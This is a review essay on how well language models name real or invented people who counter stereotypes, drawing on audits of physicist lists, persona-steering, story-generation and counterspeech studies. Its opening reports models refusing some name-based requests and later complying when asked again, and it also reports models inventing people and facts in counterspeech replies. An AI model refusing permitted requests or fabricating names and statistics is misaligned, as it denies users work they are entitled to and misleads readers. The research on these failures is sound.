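Models refused more often when Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for physicists with names perceived as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. One reply called the request for "perceived white names" deeply problematic and unethical. Others objected that a name is not a reliable sign of race.

The wording probably caused some of the refusals. Sorting people by how their names sound is a stranger and more objectionable task than naming Black physicists whose identity is publicly documented, so a model that refused the first request may answer the second.

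Refusals also affect the accuracy figures, because author factuality covers only the lists the models produced. If the more accurate models refuse a request and the less accurate ones answer it, the average falls even if no model became less accurate. The researchers gave each model up to three attempts and kept the first usable answer. Models that had refused often complied when asked again, and the researchers took this as a sign that the refusals were unstable rather than based on a principle.

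Many refusals were reasonable responses to nonsensical requests, such as one for the statistical twins of Kamala Harris, who is not a physicist. Barolo and colleagues had found that models tended to answer this request, and that Llama 3.1 70B named women of colour in influential positions in physics. That model apparently used Harris's gender and ethnicity as a guide, which shows that a demographic cue can lead a model towards people who are unusual in a field as well as away from them.

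### Changing the prompt or adding web search

Asking for an equal mix of genders produced more gender-balanced lists but made them somewhat less accurate. Asking more generally for a "diverse" list improved only the gender balance and lowered author factuality. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, made the names vary more between runs but did not broaden the kinds of people listed. It also tended to make the lists less accurate.

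The researchers tested web search only on the two Gemini models, in October 2025. Search left author factuality about the same or raised it slightly, but made the lists less diverse in gender and ethnicity. The researchers suggest that search favours people who are easy to find online, who are more often senior and based in richer countries.

When the researchers combined web search with the request for female names, author factuality barely changed and the models returned fewer usable lists. When they combined it with the request for names perceived as Black, factuality fell. These results are surprising if the models invented names because they couldn't recall enough suitable people, since web search should have helped most in that case.

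However, this isn't strong evidence against weak recall, because a search engine may return the same few famous women that the model already knew, or articles that mention one woman each. The search may also have found real physicists who are missing from the APS records, and the audit would have counted them as invented. Searching a database of physicists would be a better test than searching the open web.

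### Larger models and longer lists

In the physics audit, larger models did not consistently have better recall. Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters had an author factuality of 87%, while the version with 235 billion scored 69%. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 81%, only slightly more than the 79% of Llama 3.3 with 8 billion. The two highest scores, 93% and 91%, did come from large models, though, both from DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters each.

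Other differences between the models may hide the effect of size. The small Qwen3 model could write out intermediate steps before answering and the large one couldn't, and models with this ability were more accurate on average. A small model may also score higher because it names only very famous people. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues, who tested almost twice as many models, did find that larger ones were generally more accurate. Their study appeared in May 2026, and the newest models it tested are from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

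Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues sent language models 928,800 requests in English, German and Spanish. Each asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in a subfield such as number theory or criminology. The researchers checked the names against 6.7 million researchers in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and against OpenAlex, another database. Almost all the models scored high on author factuality but did much worse at matching the requested field and career stage.

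Among the real people named, the share who belonged to the requested field was about 30 percentage points lower in lists of five than in requests for a single name, and 42 points lower in lists of ten. The share at the right career stage was about 13 points lower in lists of ten than in single-name requests. The choice of model made little difference to either result. Asking for senior rather than junior professors raised the share at the right career stage by about 33 points, which extends the finding from physics to other disciplines.

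These lists were far too short to exhaust the world's biologists or psychologists. Even without a stereotype, though, a model can run out of people it associates strongly with a narrow subfield and career stage, and then move on to people who match only part of the request. Part of the drop may also come from the matching, because later names in a list are probably less famous and easier to confuse with someone else of the same name. In a small hand-labelled sample, the check on fields never accepted a wrong field but missed half of the correct ones.

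The user's country also affected the answers. Each prompt gave the user a role, such as a doctoral student in Ecuador looking for a supervisor. The share of recommended people who worked in the user's own country was about 18 percentage points higher for users in Japan than for users in Germany, and about 30 points lower for users in Ecuador than for users in Germany. The prompts didn't require the professors to work in the user's country, so someone based elsewhere isn't necessarily a wrong answer. Still, this order is what one would expect if models have learned about many researchers in Japan and few in Ecuador.

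### Audits that found little bias

When users simply ask for experts, models don't always favour the majority group. In the lists that Barolo and colleagues collected between December 2024 and January 2025, the shares of men and women roughly followed the APS records. Both shares were slightly too high because the models named too few people with gender-neutral names. White researchers were over-represented and Asian researchers under-represented.

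Four of the six models in that study named only men when asked for the five most influential physicists. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because if 12% of the candidates were women, a model drawing five names at random would name only men about 53% of the time (0.88⁵). The share of women among the most famous physicists of the past century is probably lower, which would make all-male lists even more likely. Models also favour prize-winners. Nobel laureates made up nearly half of the recommendations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, whereas a random draw of academics would include about one laureate in every 3,000 names.

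Kalhor and Mashhadi report that their earlier study of coauthor lists found ethnic bias but no gender bias. The lists included too many Asian and white names and were more accurate for researchers from those groups. *Who Gets Recommended?*, a 2024 study by Tian and colleagues, found no significant skew by gender or race in the scholars that models recommended. *Dreaming Up Authors*, from November 2026, found only a modest ethnic skew even among invented names. However, Rhue and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 answered factual questions about notable people differently depending on gender, and that the difference was smaller but still present in GPT-4.

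These results are evidence against the idea that models generally underrepresent women or minorities in their answers. They are weaker evidence about how models handle requests for counterexamples. A model that names women in proportion to their numbers when asked for ten physicists can still run out of names when asked for 100 women physicists. An open request lets the model choose the people it recalls best, so the answer doesn't reveal gaps in its knowledge of women.

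All the models in the three *Whose Name Comes Up?* audits and the coauthor study date from 2025 or earlier. How often they invented people is therefore a poor guide to the leading models of December 2026, which may recall more people or be more likely to stop at 48 names instead of inventing more.

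## Invented characters who do not fit the stereotype

The audits of real names couldn't separate weak recall from stereotyping. Invented characters can help, because they don't require a model to recall anyone.

Some tests state the atypical trait and check whether the model keeps it. Others state only one trait, such as a job, and record what the model adds. The second kind shows the model's defaults, but those defaults don't contradict anything the user asked for.

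### Characters with atypical opinions

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested whether models can write in the voice of someone whose opinion is unusual for their group. Each persona combined a group with an opinion. They called a persona incongruous if survey data showed that members of the group were less likely to hold the opinion:

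p(opinion | group) < p(opinion | opposite group)

A political liberal who supports higher military spending is one example of a character who does not fit the stereotype. Such people need not be rare, because the definition compares one group with another. If 40% of liberals and 70% of conservatives held an opinion, it would be incongruous for a liberal, even though millions of liberals would hold it. In an analysis of one Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

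The researchers used three pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, and men and women. For each pair, they chose 20 relevant opinions on which the two groups differed most in Pew's surveys. They combined each of the 60 opinions with both groups in its pair, which gave one congruous and one incongruous persona, so an opinion that is hard to express would lower both scores. They also tested each opinion with no group attached.

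GPT-3.5 and six versions of Llama 2, with 7 or 70 billion parameters, wrote 105,000 statements that the persona was supposed to agree with and other people were not. GPT-4 then judged which of two opposing opinions each statement supported. Its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements (Cohen's kappa was 0.81). The steerability score is the share of statements that supported the requested opinion.

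| Topic | No group stated | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap between personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

The average gap was 9.7 points. For incongruous political personas, about one statement in four supported the wrong opinion, compared with one in 13 for congruous ones.

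Models expressed the opinions about as well when the prompt stated no group as when it stated a matching one, so they had the information they needed. Their scores fell when the prompt stated a group that didn't match, although the requested opinion was the same. This drop is better evidence for the stereotype explanation than any of the errors with real names, and it resembles knowledge overshadowing. The effect was only partial, however. The lowest score on incongruous personas for any model and topic was 63.8%, whereas a model that ignored the requested opinion and wrote what the group usually thinks would probably score below 50%.

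Some of the gap may instead come from a lack of training text. A liberal may support military spending for different reasons than a conservative does, and the training data may contain few of those arguments. The scoring may also penalise realistic answers. Someone with mixed views might say that they would rather fund schools but that the army needs the money, and the judge has to pick one side. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the human raters tended to disagree about statements that mentioned both opinions or were only loosely related to either.

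The gap also varied between models. With incongruous personas, GPT-3.5 fell from 100% to 83.5% on politics but only from 99.4% to 98.1% on race, and it rose slightly on gender, from 98.0% to 98.6%. In the four Tulu 2 models, the political gap was 24 to 26 points with 7 billion parameters and 9 to 11 points with 70 billion. In Meta's chat versions of Llama 2, it was about 15 points at both sizes. All seven models are far behind current ones. The gender results also concern opinions rather than jobs, so they don't show how often a model would write a male nurse as a woman.

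Liu and colleagues suspect that models overgeneralise from the group, because most of its members hold the usual opinion. They did not test this explanation.

### Correct but repetitive characters

GPT-3.5 followed the descriptions best, but its statements were the least varied. To measure variety, the researchers represented each statement's meaning as a list of numbers and averaged the distances between statements written for the same prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 0.186, while the other models scored between 0.353 and 0.535.

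A model could score 100% on steerability by writing the same sentence 50 times. Such repetition matters little to someone who wants one statement, but a researcher who asked GPT-3.5 to simulate a thousand liberal supporters of military spending would get much the same person each time.

Statements written for incongruous personas were slightly less varied than those for congruous ones (0.416 against 0.431). They also exaggerated the features of a group less, scoring 0.114 against 0.146 on a measure of caricature. Stereotyped language fits a conservative with a typically conservative opinion better than one with an unexpected opinion.

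### Predicting what atypical people think

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) tried to make small models better at handling personas that do not fit the stereotype. The model received a short backstory for a real survey respondent, such as a conservative with an income of $50,000 to $60,000, and had to pick the answer that respondent had given to a multiple-choice question.

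They called a case incongruous if the respondent's answer differed from the most common answer in the respondent's group. By this definition, 61% of their 9,106 cases were incongruous. A majority can be incongruous because, on many questions with several options, only a minority of a group chooses the most common answer, so most people are atypical of their group.

Their method, QuirkyMind, leaves the original model unchanged and adds small trainable parts. One part turns a summary of the backstory and question into 32 "soft tokens", which the model processes like words although they don't correspond to any. Training alternates between two tasks. One brings the model's internal representation of the persona closer to the respondent's answer than to the other options, by reducing

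loss = −log( exp(s(r)) / Σ exp(s(r′)) )

Here r is the respondent's answer, the sum runs over all the options r′, and s measures how similar an option is to the persona. The loss is small only when r is much more similar to the persona than the other options are. The other task adjusts the soft tokens to make the model more likely to write r. Training repeats both tasks over a series of questions, because a model's answers tend to drift away from the backstory as a conversation gets longer.

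This method raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model from 26.8% to 38.2% on incongruous cases and from 28.5% to 40.6% on congruous ones. A Qwen model improved by similar amounts. Without the method, all three models in the study scored less than two points lower on incongruous cases than on congruous ones.

Liu and colleagues found larger gaps, but their task was different. Their prompts stated the atypical opinion, and the model only had to express it. The untrained models in the newer study had to guess the opinion from a backstory that may have said little about it. The accuracy of these untrained models was also close to chance for a question with four options, the number in the examples that Chu and colleagues print. A stereotype can't lower a model's score much if the model is barely better than chance on typical people.

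The untrained models may have ignored the backstories. All three scored exactly 13.8% on politics and 24.5% on journalism, which is unlikely unless they kept choosing the same option. If they did, part of the improvement after training may come from learning which answers are common, and not from representing unusual people better. On incongruous cases, Mistral's accuracy rose from 12.3% to 45.6% in politics but stayed at 57.5% on global affairs.

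The researchers also sorted about 400 errors by cause. In 12.5% of them, a persona with conflicting views became consistent, as when a social liberal who supports military spending loses one of those views. Chu and colleagues attribute this partly to their training method, which may penalise contradictions, and partly to data that comes mostly from people with consistent views. The most common error (36%) was that the backstory's influence faded over a long conversation. Others came from losing detail when compressing the backstory or from failing to express it in words. Most failures therefore had causes that could also affect a typical persona.

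### What models add when the request leaves it open

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) studied the details that 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, give characters by default. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a low income, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. The model wrote a story of about 200 words and chose everything else about the character. Combining 79 attributes with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages, or about 650,000 in total.

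Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's age, religion, job and other attributes. To find associations, the researchers calculated

lift(a, b) = p(b | a) / p(b)

where a is the attribute in the prompt and b is one that the model added. A lift of 2 means that b appeared twice as often with a as it did overall. The researchers kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580.

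They recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge which of these associations were harmful. About eight people rated each association on a five-point scale for whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype, and it counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Of the 784 associations found by pooling all ten languages, 118 (15%) met this standard. Every model produced some, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

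All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often. In 12 of the models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were Jewish about nine times as often as characters overall.

Some of these associations may reflect base rates. The raters judged 26 of the 50 associations they considered most harmful to be common in reality, including the link between low income and a basic education. They did not judge the link between Jewish people and finance to be common. These are the opinions of a mostly white British panel, not statistics, but they show that people can regard a pattern as both real and harmful. The panel could also have missed stereotypes familiar only in other countries.

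None of the main prompts asked for someone atypical, so an association also doesn't show that a model failed to follow such a request. A lift of 2 could mean that an attribute rose from 5% to 10% of characters, and nine in ten would still lack it.

The threshold also misses some stereotypes. Because p(b | a) can't be more than 1, the lift can't be more than 1 / p(b). According to the summary that Le Jeune and colleagues published online, 60% of the main characters in GPT-5.4's stories were women, so the lift for "woman" could be at most about 1.7, even if every secretary were a woman. Starting from a stated gender and looking at the job avoids most of this problem. In that direction, only three models linked women with administrative work strongly enough to meet the threshold.

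The associations also depended on the language of the prompt, so a character who goes against a model's associations in one language may fit them in another. About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models described Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost only in languages tied to developing countries.

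Some links between attributes may be indirect. When writing in English, models often gave Christian characters harmful attributes, and the researchers suspect this was because the models associated the word "Christian" with working-class Latin American immigrants. Comparing attributes in pairs can't separate the effect of religion from that of origin.

Models often rate these associations as harmful. On the same rating task, the 23 models' average ratings correlated fairly well with the human ones (0.62). The models slightly underestimated harm linked to education, income and religion, and slightly overestimated it for gender. But all of them wrote stories with associations that they themselves rated as harmful. In a separate comparison, prompts that forbade stereotypes tended to reduce harmful associations, but prompts that asked for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

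### Who appears in the stories

Older tests of gender stereotypes gave models much less freedom. Kotek and colleagues (2023) used sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and found that models often relied on stereotypes to decide who "she" was. Either person could have been late, so choosing the nurse doesn't contradict the sentence. Turning the male nurse at the altar into a bride is a more serious error, because the nurse's gender was already clear from the text.

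In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a person in one of 106 occupations. They repeated each request 75 times and did not specify the person's gender. They inferred it from the character's name, a method that was right 98.8% of the time in a hand-checked sample.

Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters, depending on the model. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men reached that share in only five. GPT-2 XL, a model from before companies routinely tuned models on human preferences, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. The researchers suggest that tuning caused the reversal. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in its size and training text.

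Although the models wrote about more women, they mostly kept the stereotyped order of the occupations. The researchers ranked the jobs from most female to most male in each model's stories. They compared this ranking with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For Google's Gemma 2 27B, τ was 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the labour statistics. If there were no ties, the model put about 86% of pairs of jobs in the same order as the ratings, and about 81% in the same order as the statistics. All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the statistics. Part of the difference may arise because the labour statistics combine some jobs that the ratings separate, such as writer and author.

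Adding women to every occupation makes some atypical characters, such as women lawyers, more common and others, such as male nurses, rarer. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found this pattern when it compared invented workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics. Women were over-represented on average, including among nurses and childcare workers, where they were already the majority. Men, however, were most over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, so both male nurses and female electricians were rarer among the invented workers than in the real workforce.

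The findings on race are less consistent. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, the share of white workers was about 31 percentage points too low on average and the share of Black workers about 9 points too low, while Hispanic and Asian workers were over-represented. But *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), which inferred race from the names in generated stories, found white names up to 34% more common than in the US population and names from minority groups less common. The two studies gave models different tasks and measured race differently, so the difference in their results doesn't show that models changed.

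Some groups rarely appear in generated stories unless the user asks for them. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, non-binary characters appeared about a tenth as often as in census data, and fewer than 3% of the stories depicted a non-heterosexual relationship. When a user does ask for a non-binary character, the stories in StereoTales suggest that the character will be disproportionately likely to work in the arts.

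### How the stories portray them

Counting women or non-binary characters doesn't show how a model describes them. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) examined both the counts and the descriptions for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations without mentioning gender, then inferred each person's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Ms." On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, even in occupations where most real workers are men.

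For each occupation, the researchers found the words that distinguished the women's descriptions from the men's. They then asked the models explicitly for women and for men in the same jobs and collected the distinguishing words again. They compared the lists with a score:

score(S) = d(S, W) − d(S, M)

S is a list of words from descriptions where the model chose the gender. W and M are the lists from descriptions of women and of men that the model wrote on request, and d is the average distance in meaning from each word in S to the nearest word in the list S is compared with. A negative score means S is closer to how the model describes women on request. The researchers first removed pronouns, which would differ anyway.

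The lists for women and men had significantly different scores, so the models described the genders differently even when the user hadn't mentioned gender. Although the newer models wrote about more women, the difference in scores was larger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

When GPT-4o-mini described engineers, the words distinctive of women included "empowered" and "young", while those distinctive of men included "startup" and "technical". Across occupations, Mickel and colleagues found that words such as "compassionate" and "empathetic" were more typical of the women's descriptions. Words about being an inspiration were also more typical of women, and earlier research on women entrepreneurs had linked such words to harm. The score doesn't distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones, so this part of the argument depends on how the researchers interpreted the words. A word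 can also be statistically distinctive even if it appears in only a minority of biographies.

Changing who appears in a model's output without regard to context can also cause errors. Mickel and colleagues recall that Google apologised after its Gemini model answered requests for a portrait of an American Founding Father with images of people who appeared to be Black, Asian or Indigenous, although no such Founding Fathers existed.

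When an invented character contradicts one stereotype, a portrayal that relies on another can undo part of the benefit. A story about a woman engineer contradicts the belief that engineers are men, but if it dwells on her compassion and barely mentions her technical work, it repeats a stereotype about women. A test that checked only the character's gender and job would count the story as a success.

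## Counterexamples as replies to prejudice

A reply to a prejudiced remark usually needs real people as counterexamples, whereas a story can contradict a stereotype with an invented character. If a reply describes a sober Scot and the reader finds out that he doesn't exist, the reader has no reason to think differently about Scots. Researchers have mostly tested such replies by asking people how convincing they are, and have much less often checked whether the people and facts in them are real.

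### Believable replies that are not true

In *What Makes a Good Counter-Stereotype?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) compared 11 strategies for answering a stereotype, including counterexamples, statistics, humour and warnings about the consequences of prejudice. They chose 18 stereotypes common in North America, such as "Rich people are greedy" and "Canadians are polite". They used 198 prompts to have ChatGPT answer each stereotype with each strategy, in one sentence written like a tweet. For counterexamples, they requested "examples of real people". The four researchers themselves judged whether each reply used the requested strategy, whether it could offend someone and whether it was believable.

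The researchers found nearly all the replies believable. They mention one exception, a claim that women are less likely than men to provide unpaid care to relatives. But when they checked the facts in the counterexamples and the statistical replies, about 40% were wrong or impossible to confirm. This percentage is rough because the two strategies produced only 36 replies in total. It also combines false statements with vague ones, such as "9.3% of Jewish households live in poverty", which could be true in one country and year and false in another. The researchers don't report how many of the errors were wrong names.

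Believable but false replies are dangerous because most readers judge only whether a reply sounds right. The researchers rated believability partly because they expected that most users wouldn't check the facts. A moderator who approved every believable reply would have published almost all of the errors.

A believable figure can make a stereotype look more accurate than it is. In reply to "Muslims are terrorists", ChatGPT cited a university study as finding that less than 0.1% of Muslims had been involved in terrorism. The reply passed the believability check because "less than" also covers much smaller numbers. But there are nearly two billion Muslims, so 0.1% would be almost two million people. The annotators worried that the figure vastly overstated the real share and rated the reply extremely poor.

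Some replies were accurate but didn't contradict the stereotype. To counter the claim that women are natural caretakers, ChatGPT named Jane Goodall, who devoted her life to studying and protecting chimpanzees. Protecting animals is a form of care, so she is hardly an exception.

Other stereotypes can't have counterexamples because they are rules about how people should behave. A man who cries breaks the rule "Men should never cry" but doesn't refute it. ChatGPT replied to this stereotype with a statistic about how often men cry, and some annotators considered the reply ineffective for this reason.

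### The strategy that failed most often

ChatGPT had the most trouble with a strategy called broadening exceptions, which points to people outside the group who have the stereotyped trait. For "Rich people are greedy", this could be a poor person known for greed. More than 70% of the attempts failed. The model usually wrote instead that anyone can have the trait, for example that people of all incomes can be greedy.

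Fraser and colleagues thought that such examples are difficult to produce. That would fit weak recall, because few poor people become famous, and fewer still for greed. The same team's follow-up study, *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and colleagues, 2024), makes this explanation less likely. It used the same prompts with 20 negative stereotypes about men or women. Broadening exceptions failed in 16 of 20 cases, again mostly because the model wrote about people in general. But an answer to "Men are egoistic" only had to say that women can be egoistic too, which requires no knowledge of obscure people.

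The researchers suspected that ChatGPT was avoiding negative statements about social groups. This is plausible for a model tuned to be inoffensive, but it can't explain every failure. In the 2023 study, the model made the same substitution for "Women are natural caretakers", even though saying that men can be caring wouldn't insult anyone.

The wording of the prompts may be a simpler cause. In one prompt, ChatGPT had to broaden the statement to "other groups that have this trait", and in the prompt for the general strategy, it had to broaden it to "all people that have this trait". A model could easily treat these as the same request. Neither prompt required a named person, so the high failure rate is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT could have named a greedy poor person.

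Ordinary counterexamples did much better. Nejadgholi and colleagues rejected only two of the 20 that ChatGPT wrote for the gender stereotypes. They gave it the stereotype and asked for real people who counter it, whereas the 2023 essentialism study asked only for members of the group. If stereotypes learned in training kept the model from giving such examples, most of its replies should have failed. The result therefore counts against a simple claim that language models can't give examples of people who contradict a stereotype.

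However, the researchers checked only whether each reply used the right strategy and countered the stereotype, not whether it was true. A reply that named an invented woman as a great scientist would have passed. Their definition of a counterexample also accepted subgroups, so a reply could succeed without naming anyone.

The stereotypes also made the task easier for the model. Many texts list famous women scientists and leaders, but probably far fewer list famous Ethiopians. Several of the traits, such as being submissive or insensitive, are also matters of opinion, so an answer is hard to reject. The two rejections therefore show that ChatGPT could usually write something that looked like a counterexample about men or women, but not how often the person existed and fitted the description.

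The team then asked 75 people in the United States to rate the replies, and about 12 people rated each one. Participants rated counterexamples among the less effective strategies. They preferred facts, and statements that anyone can have the trait. On a scale from −1 to 1, counterexamples to stereotypes about women scored 0.26 points higher than counterexamples to stereotypes about men. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT is generally better at answering stereotypes about women because people have written so many rebuttals of them. If so, written rebuttals would help a model most with the prejudices that people already discuss most.

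### What people and models write when nobody specifies a strategy

A model that can produce counterexamples on request may still rarely use them. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (Mun, Vianna and colleagues, 2023) compared models' replies with those people wrote on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds and mark the comments that succeed. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Alpaca, an early open model, the same kinds of posts and asked how to respond. They measured how often the replies contained a counterexample or a general denunciation, such as calling the stereotype hurtful.

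| Source of the reply | Contains a counterexample | Contains a general denunciation |
|---|---|---|
| People, comments that changed a mind | 43.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 55.6% |
| Alpaca | 11.4% | 32.3% |

The researchers suggest that models may have seen too few examples that contradict stereotypes. The 2023 essentialism study offers a similar explanation, but this experiment doesn't test it. The researchers didn't ask the models for counterexamples, so the figures measure what models tend to write rather than what they can write. A model can denounce a stereotype without knowing any facts about anyone, and companies may well have tuned their models to prefer such safe replies.

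Another weakness is that GPT-4 assigned the labels. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 200 replies, using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.73 for counterexamples but only 0.46 for denunciations. Answering "no" every time would have scored 0.44 for denunciations. The difference in counterexamples is therefore much better established than the one in denunciations.

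The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. A second collection contains short replies to hate speech that people wrote with a model's help. Only 12.6% of these replies contained a counterexample, and GPT-4 used every strategy more often than those writers did. ChangeMyView users write long comments to change someone's mind, so they have more room and more reason to give examples.

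Mun and colleagues did not check whether the counterexamples were correct. In a separate test, online workers chose between six kinds of reply that the researchers had written, and counterexamples were among the four most popular. The workers in the essentialism study had liked GPT-3's counterexamples least. Better writing and fewer errors could explain the difference, although the two studies also offered different alternatives. One of the researchers' counterexamples, to the claim that women are shallow, mentioned women philosophers, scientists and writers without naming anyone, so it could not give a wrong name.

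### Effects on readers

People's opinions about which reply is convincing may be a poor guide to what changes a reader's attitudes. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,247 people in the United States. Each participant read ten short social-media-style exchanges. The control group saw only neutral topics. For the other three groups, five exchanges began with a stereotype about women, such as "women are just bad at science". One group saw neutral replies to the stereotypes, one saw replies with facts against them, and one saw replies saying that anyone can have the trait.

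Participants then took an Implicit Association Test. It measures how much faster people sort words when female names share a key with family words and male names with career words than when the pairings are reversed. A bigger difference indicates a stronger automatic association. The researchers also asked participants directly about their beliefs.

Neither kind of reply made a significant difference overall, on the test or in the direct questions. Participants over 35 had weaker automatic associations after reading the facts than the control group did. Younger participants showed the opposite pattern, especially women. The researchers counted any result with a p-value below 0.1 as significant, but most studies use 0.05, which the result for younger women (p = 0.09) would not meet. They also compared many subgroups, which makes chance findings more likely. The lack of an overall effect is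 better supported than the differences by age, though five replies may be too few to change anyone.

Participants still rated both kinds of reply at about 64 out of 100 for effectiveness, but these ratings barely correlated with the strength of their automatic associations. This also casts doubt on the earlier rankings of strategies. Counterexamples may work better or worse than people expect, and the experiment can't show which, because Kiritchenko and colleagues tested only the two strategies that raters had preferred in 2024.

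They also did not check whether the replies were true. They chose replies that earlier raters had considered plausible and inoffensive. One reply cited unnamed studies as finding no significant difference in emotional stability between men and women. The experiment therefore measured the effect of plausible replies, not necessarily accurate ones. The 2023 fact-check had exposed the same gap between plausibility and accuracy.

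### Newer replies and their sources

Recent systems write more specific replies, but some studies still don't test whether the added detail is accurate. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) told small language models what sort of trait the stereotype they were replying to assigned to a group, and whether the claim was about every member, most members or the group's supposed nature. The researchers report that the replies then used more facts and counterexamples.

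In English, the average "factuality" score from human raters rose from 2.81 to 4.39 out of 5 when the prompt included these details and a plain statement of the stereotype. The score measures how many specific facts a reply contains, whether or not they are true, so invented facts could raise it. The evaluation was also small, with 25 hateful messages in each language and replies from one model.

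Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, checked facts against documents. They gave GPT-4o mini a hateful claim with a fact-checking article, a campaign group's report or both. The model wrote 324 replies, and 23 professional fact-checkers and campaign workers revised them, leaving 40% unchanged. Many edits to the other 60% made replies more natural or brought them into line with an organisation's guidelines, so that figure is not an error rate.

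One of their examples shows how a true statement about a named person can still mislead. A claim cited Barack Obama in support of stricter immigration checks, and the model replied that Obama had expressed concerns about immigration. The fact-checker added that Obama said this as a senator in 2005, and deleted a closing sentence about immigrants' contributions because it didn't suit the neutral style of fact-checking.

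Martone and colleagues point out that an earlier project asked for "fact-based" replies without supplying any documents, and that the model often made information up. Asking for facts therefore isn't enough, but supplying documents takes work. Preparing the guidelines, documents and claims took about five months of one person's time, and the researchers assessed 2,398 fact-checking articles by hand to find 427 suitable ones.

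A reply can also follow its source closely and still miss the relevant evidence. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), which tested an eight-billion-parameter model, reports that replies based on automatically retrieved passages were nearly as similar to expert replies as those based on passages chosen by experts. But the replies based on retrieved passages scored lower when the researchers compared them with the expert-chosen evidence instead of the passages the model had received. A model asked for a counterexample could similarly repeat a biography accurately, even though its subject doesn't belong to the stereotyped group.

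None of this work tested names. The documents mainly concern claims about whole groups, such as migrants or Muslims. A fact-check on immigration may contain everything needed to correct a false statistic without mentioning any migrant who would make a good counterexample.

### Why a true counterexample may fail to persuade

Even a perfect counterexample has limited force as an argument. Suppose someone believes 90% of Scots are drunkards. Scotland has about 5.5 million people, so this belief allows for about 550,000 exceptions, and learning that Ewan McGregor is one of them shouldn't change it. Many stereotypes also allow exceptions. Annotators classed only about a tenth of the English-language stereotypes that Damo and colleagues collected as claims without exceptions.

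Examples in a reply are weaker still as evidence because the writer picked them. Someone who met ten Scots at random and found them all sober would have good evidence against the stereotype. Ten sober Scots listed in a reply are much weaker evidence, because the writer searched for exceptions and would have found ten whether sober Scots made up 10% or 99% of the population.

Another obstacle is what psychologists call subtyping. People often put someone who contradicts a stereotype in a special category and leave their view of the group unchanged. For example, someone who expects lawyers to be outgoing may decide that a shy lawyer is an unusual kind of lawyer. In *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, Kunda and Oleson (1995) concluded that people use the person's other attributes to justify treating them as an exception.

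If so, the people language models name most easily may be among the easiest to dismiss. Celebrities differ from most people in many ways, such as wealth, talent and fame, so a reader can decide that Barack Obama is too exceptional to reveal anything about other Black people. An ordinary man with a job would be harder to dismiss, but a model is less likely to recall his name. This is an inference from the two lines of research, and no experiment has compared famous and obscure counterexamples from a language model.

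The annotators in the study by Fraser and colleagues gave a similar reason for their low ratings. They felt that citing one or two people who didn't fit a stereotype was unconvincing, because readers would see them as "the exception that proves the rule".

The best-known evidence that examples can reduce bias comes from Dasgupta and Greenwald (2001). One group of participants took what they thought was a general knowledge test, which showed admired Black Americans, such as Martin Luther King and Colin Powell, and hated white Americans, such as the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. A control group saw flowers and insects. On an Implicit Association Test afterwards, the first group's automatic preference for white people was 0.94 standard deviations weaker than the control group's, which is a large difference. But the groups did not differ significantly when the researchers asked about their racial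 attitudes directly.

This split would make sense if participants treated the admired people as exceptions and kept their conscious beliefs, as Fraser and colleagues suggest. But the experiment compared only 18 people with 15. When Joy-Gaba and Nosek repeated it in 2010 with large samples, they found weaker effects, with differences of 0.17 and 0.14 standard deviations.

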